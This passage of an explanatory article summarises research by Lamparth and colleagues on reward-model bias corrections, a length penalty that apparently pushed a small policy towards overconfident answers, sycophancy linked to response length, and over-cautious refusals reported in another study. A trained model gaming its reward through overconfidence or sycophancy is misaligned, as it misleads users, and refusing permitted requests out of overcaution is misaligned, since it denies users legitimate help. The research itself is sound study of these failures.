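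The theorem shows that a good score can't guarantee a good outcome, but scores can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied misleading answers) trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO.

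### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found evidence that five of them had made responses worse in at least one setting. For two of the five, the evidence came from the reviewers' own tests, in which reward models chose the best of 64 responses. One of those two was the hidden-state correction by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked with Lamparth on the review. It improved the selected responses for four reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

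Another twelve papers reported better policies but didn't adequately track changes in other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 had enough evidence to show that its correction removed a bias without introducing or strengthening another. This standard is demanding, and the paper that applies it also proposes it, so the result shows how little researchers have checked, but not how often corrections fail.

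The researchers ask anyone who proposes a correction to test it on a policy, using either best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning. Their test report should cover response quality and, at a minimum, changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. It should also include the spread of scores before and after the correction, and results for at least two reference policies from different lineages. Even then, the developer could claim only that none of the measured features had got worse.

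Sycophancy is on the list because it can be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. By the covariance formula, a length penalty on such responses would encourage endorsement. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave up its answer when a user objected.

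### How much can one small model show?

The training experiment provides only thin evidence that substitution happens in practice, though the proof that fixed tests can miss a substitution doesn't depend on that experiment. The researchers used one reward model, one set of prompts and one policy with 3 billion parameters, and they trained only a small set of added weights. They capped responses at 256 tokens during training, which is short for a chat assistant. Results also varied a lot across the four runs with the highest penalty, where the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 29% to 52%. With the penalty of 4, the signs of overconfidence were at or near the threshold of statistical significance.

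In the experiment, the policy was probably still far from the optimum that the theorem describes. At that optimum, with $\beta$ at 0.02 and the penalty at 8, removing ten tokens without otherwise affecting the score would multiply a response's odds by $e^{40}$, but average length fell by only 17%.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation depends on the reward model favouring confidence among the policy's own responses, which they didn't check. They also didn't measure whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, although they think this is unlikely.

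Some support comes from other models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The policies still got worse late in training, this time through over-cautious refusals. But Miao and colleagues gave only examples of the refusals and didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

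It therefore seems likely that a length penalty can have side effects in larger models, but not that it will usually make them overconfident. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with larger policies, several reward models and a higher length limit. They could also add a condition in which the reward model does not reward confident wording. If accuracy on TriviaQA still fell in that condition, the policy's shift towards confidence would not be the cause.
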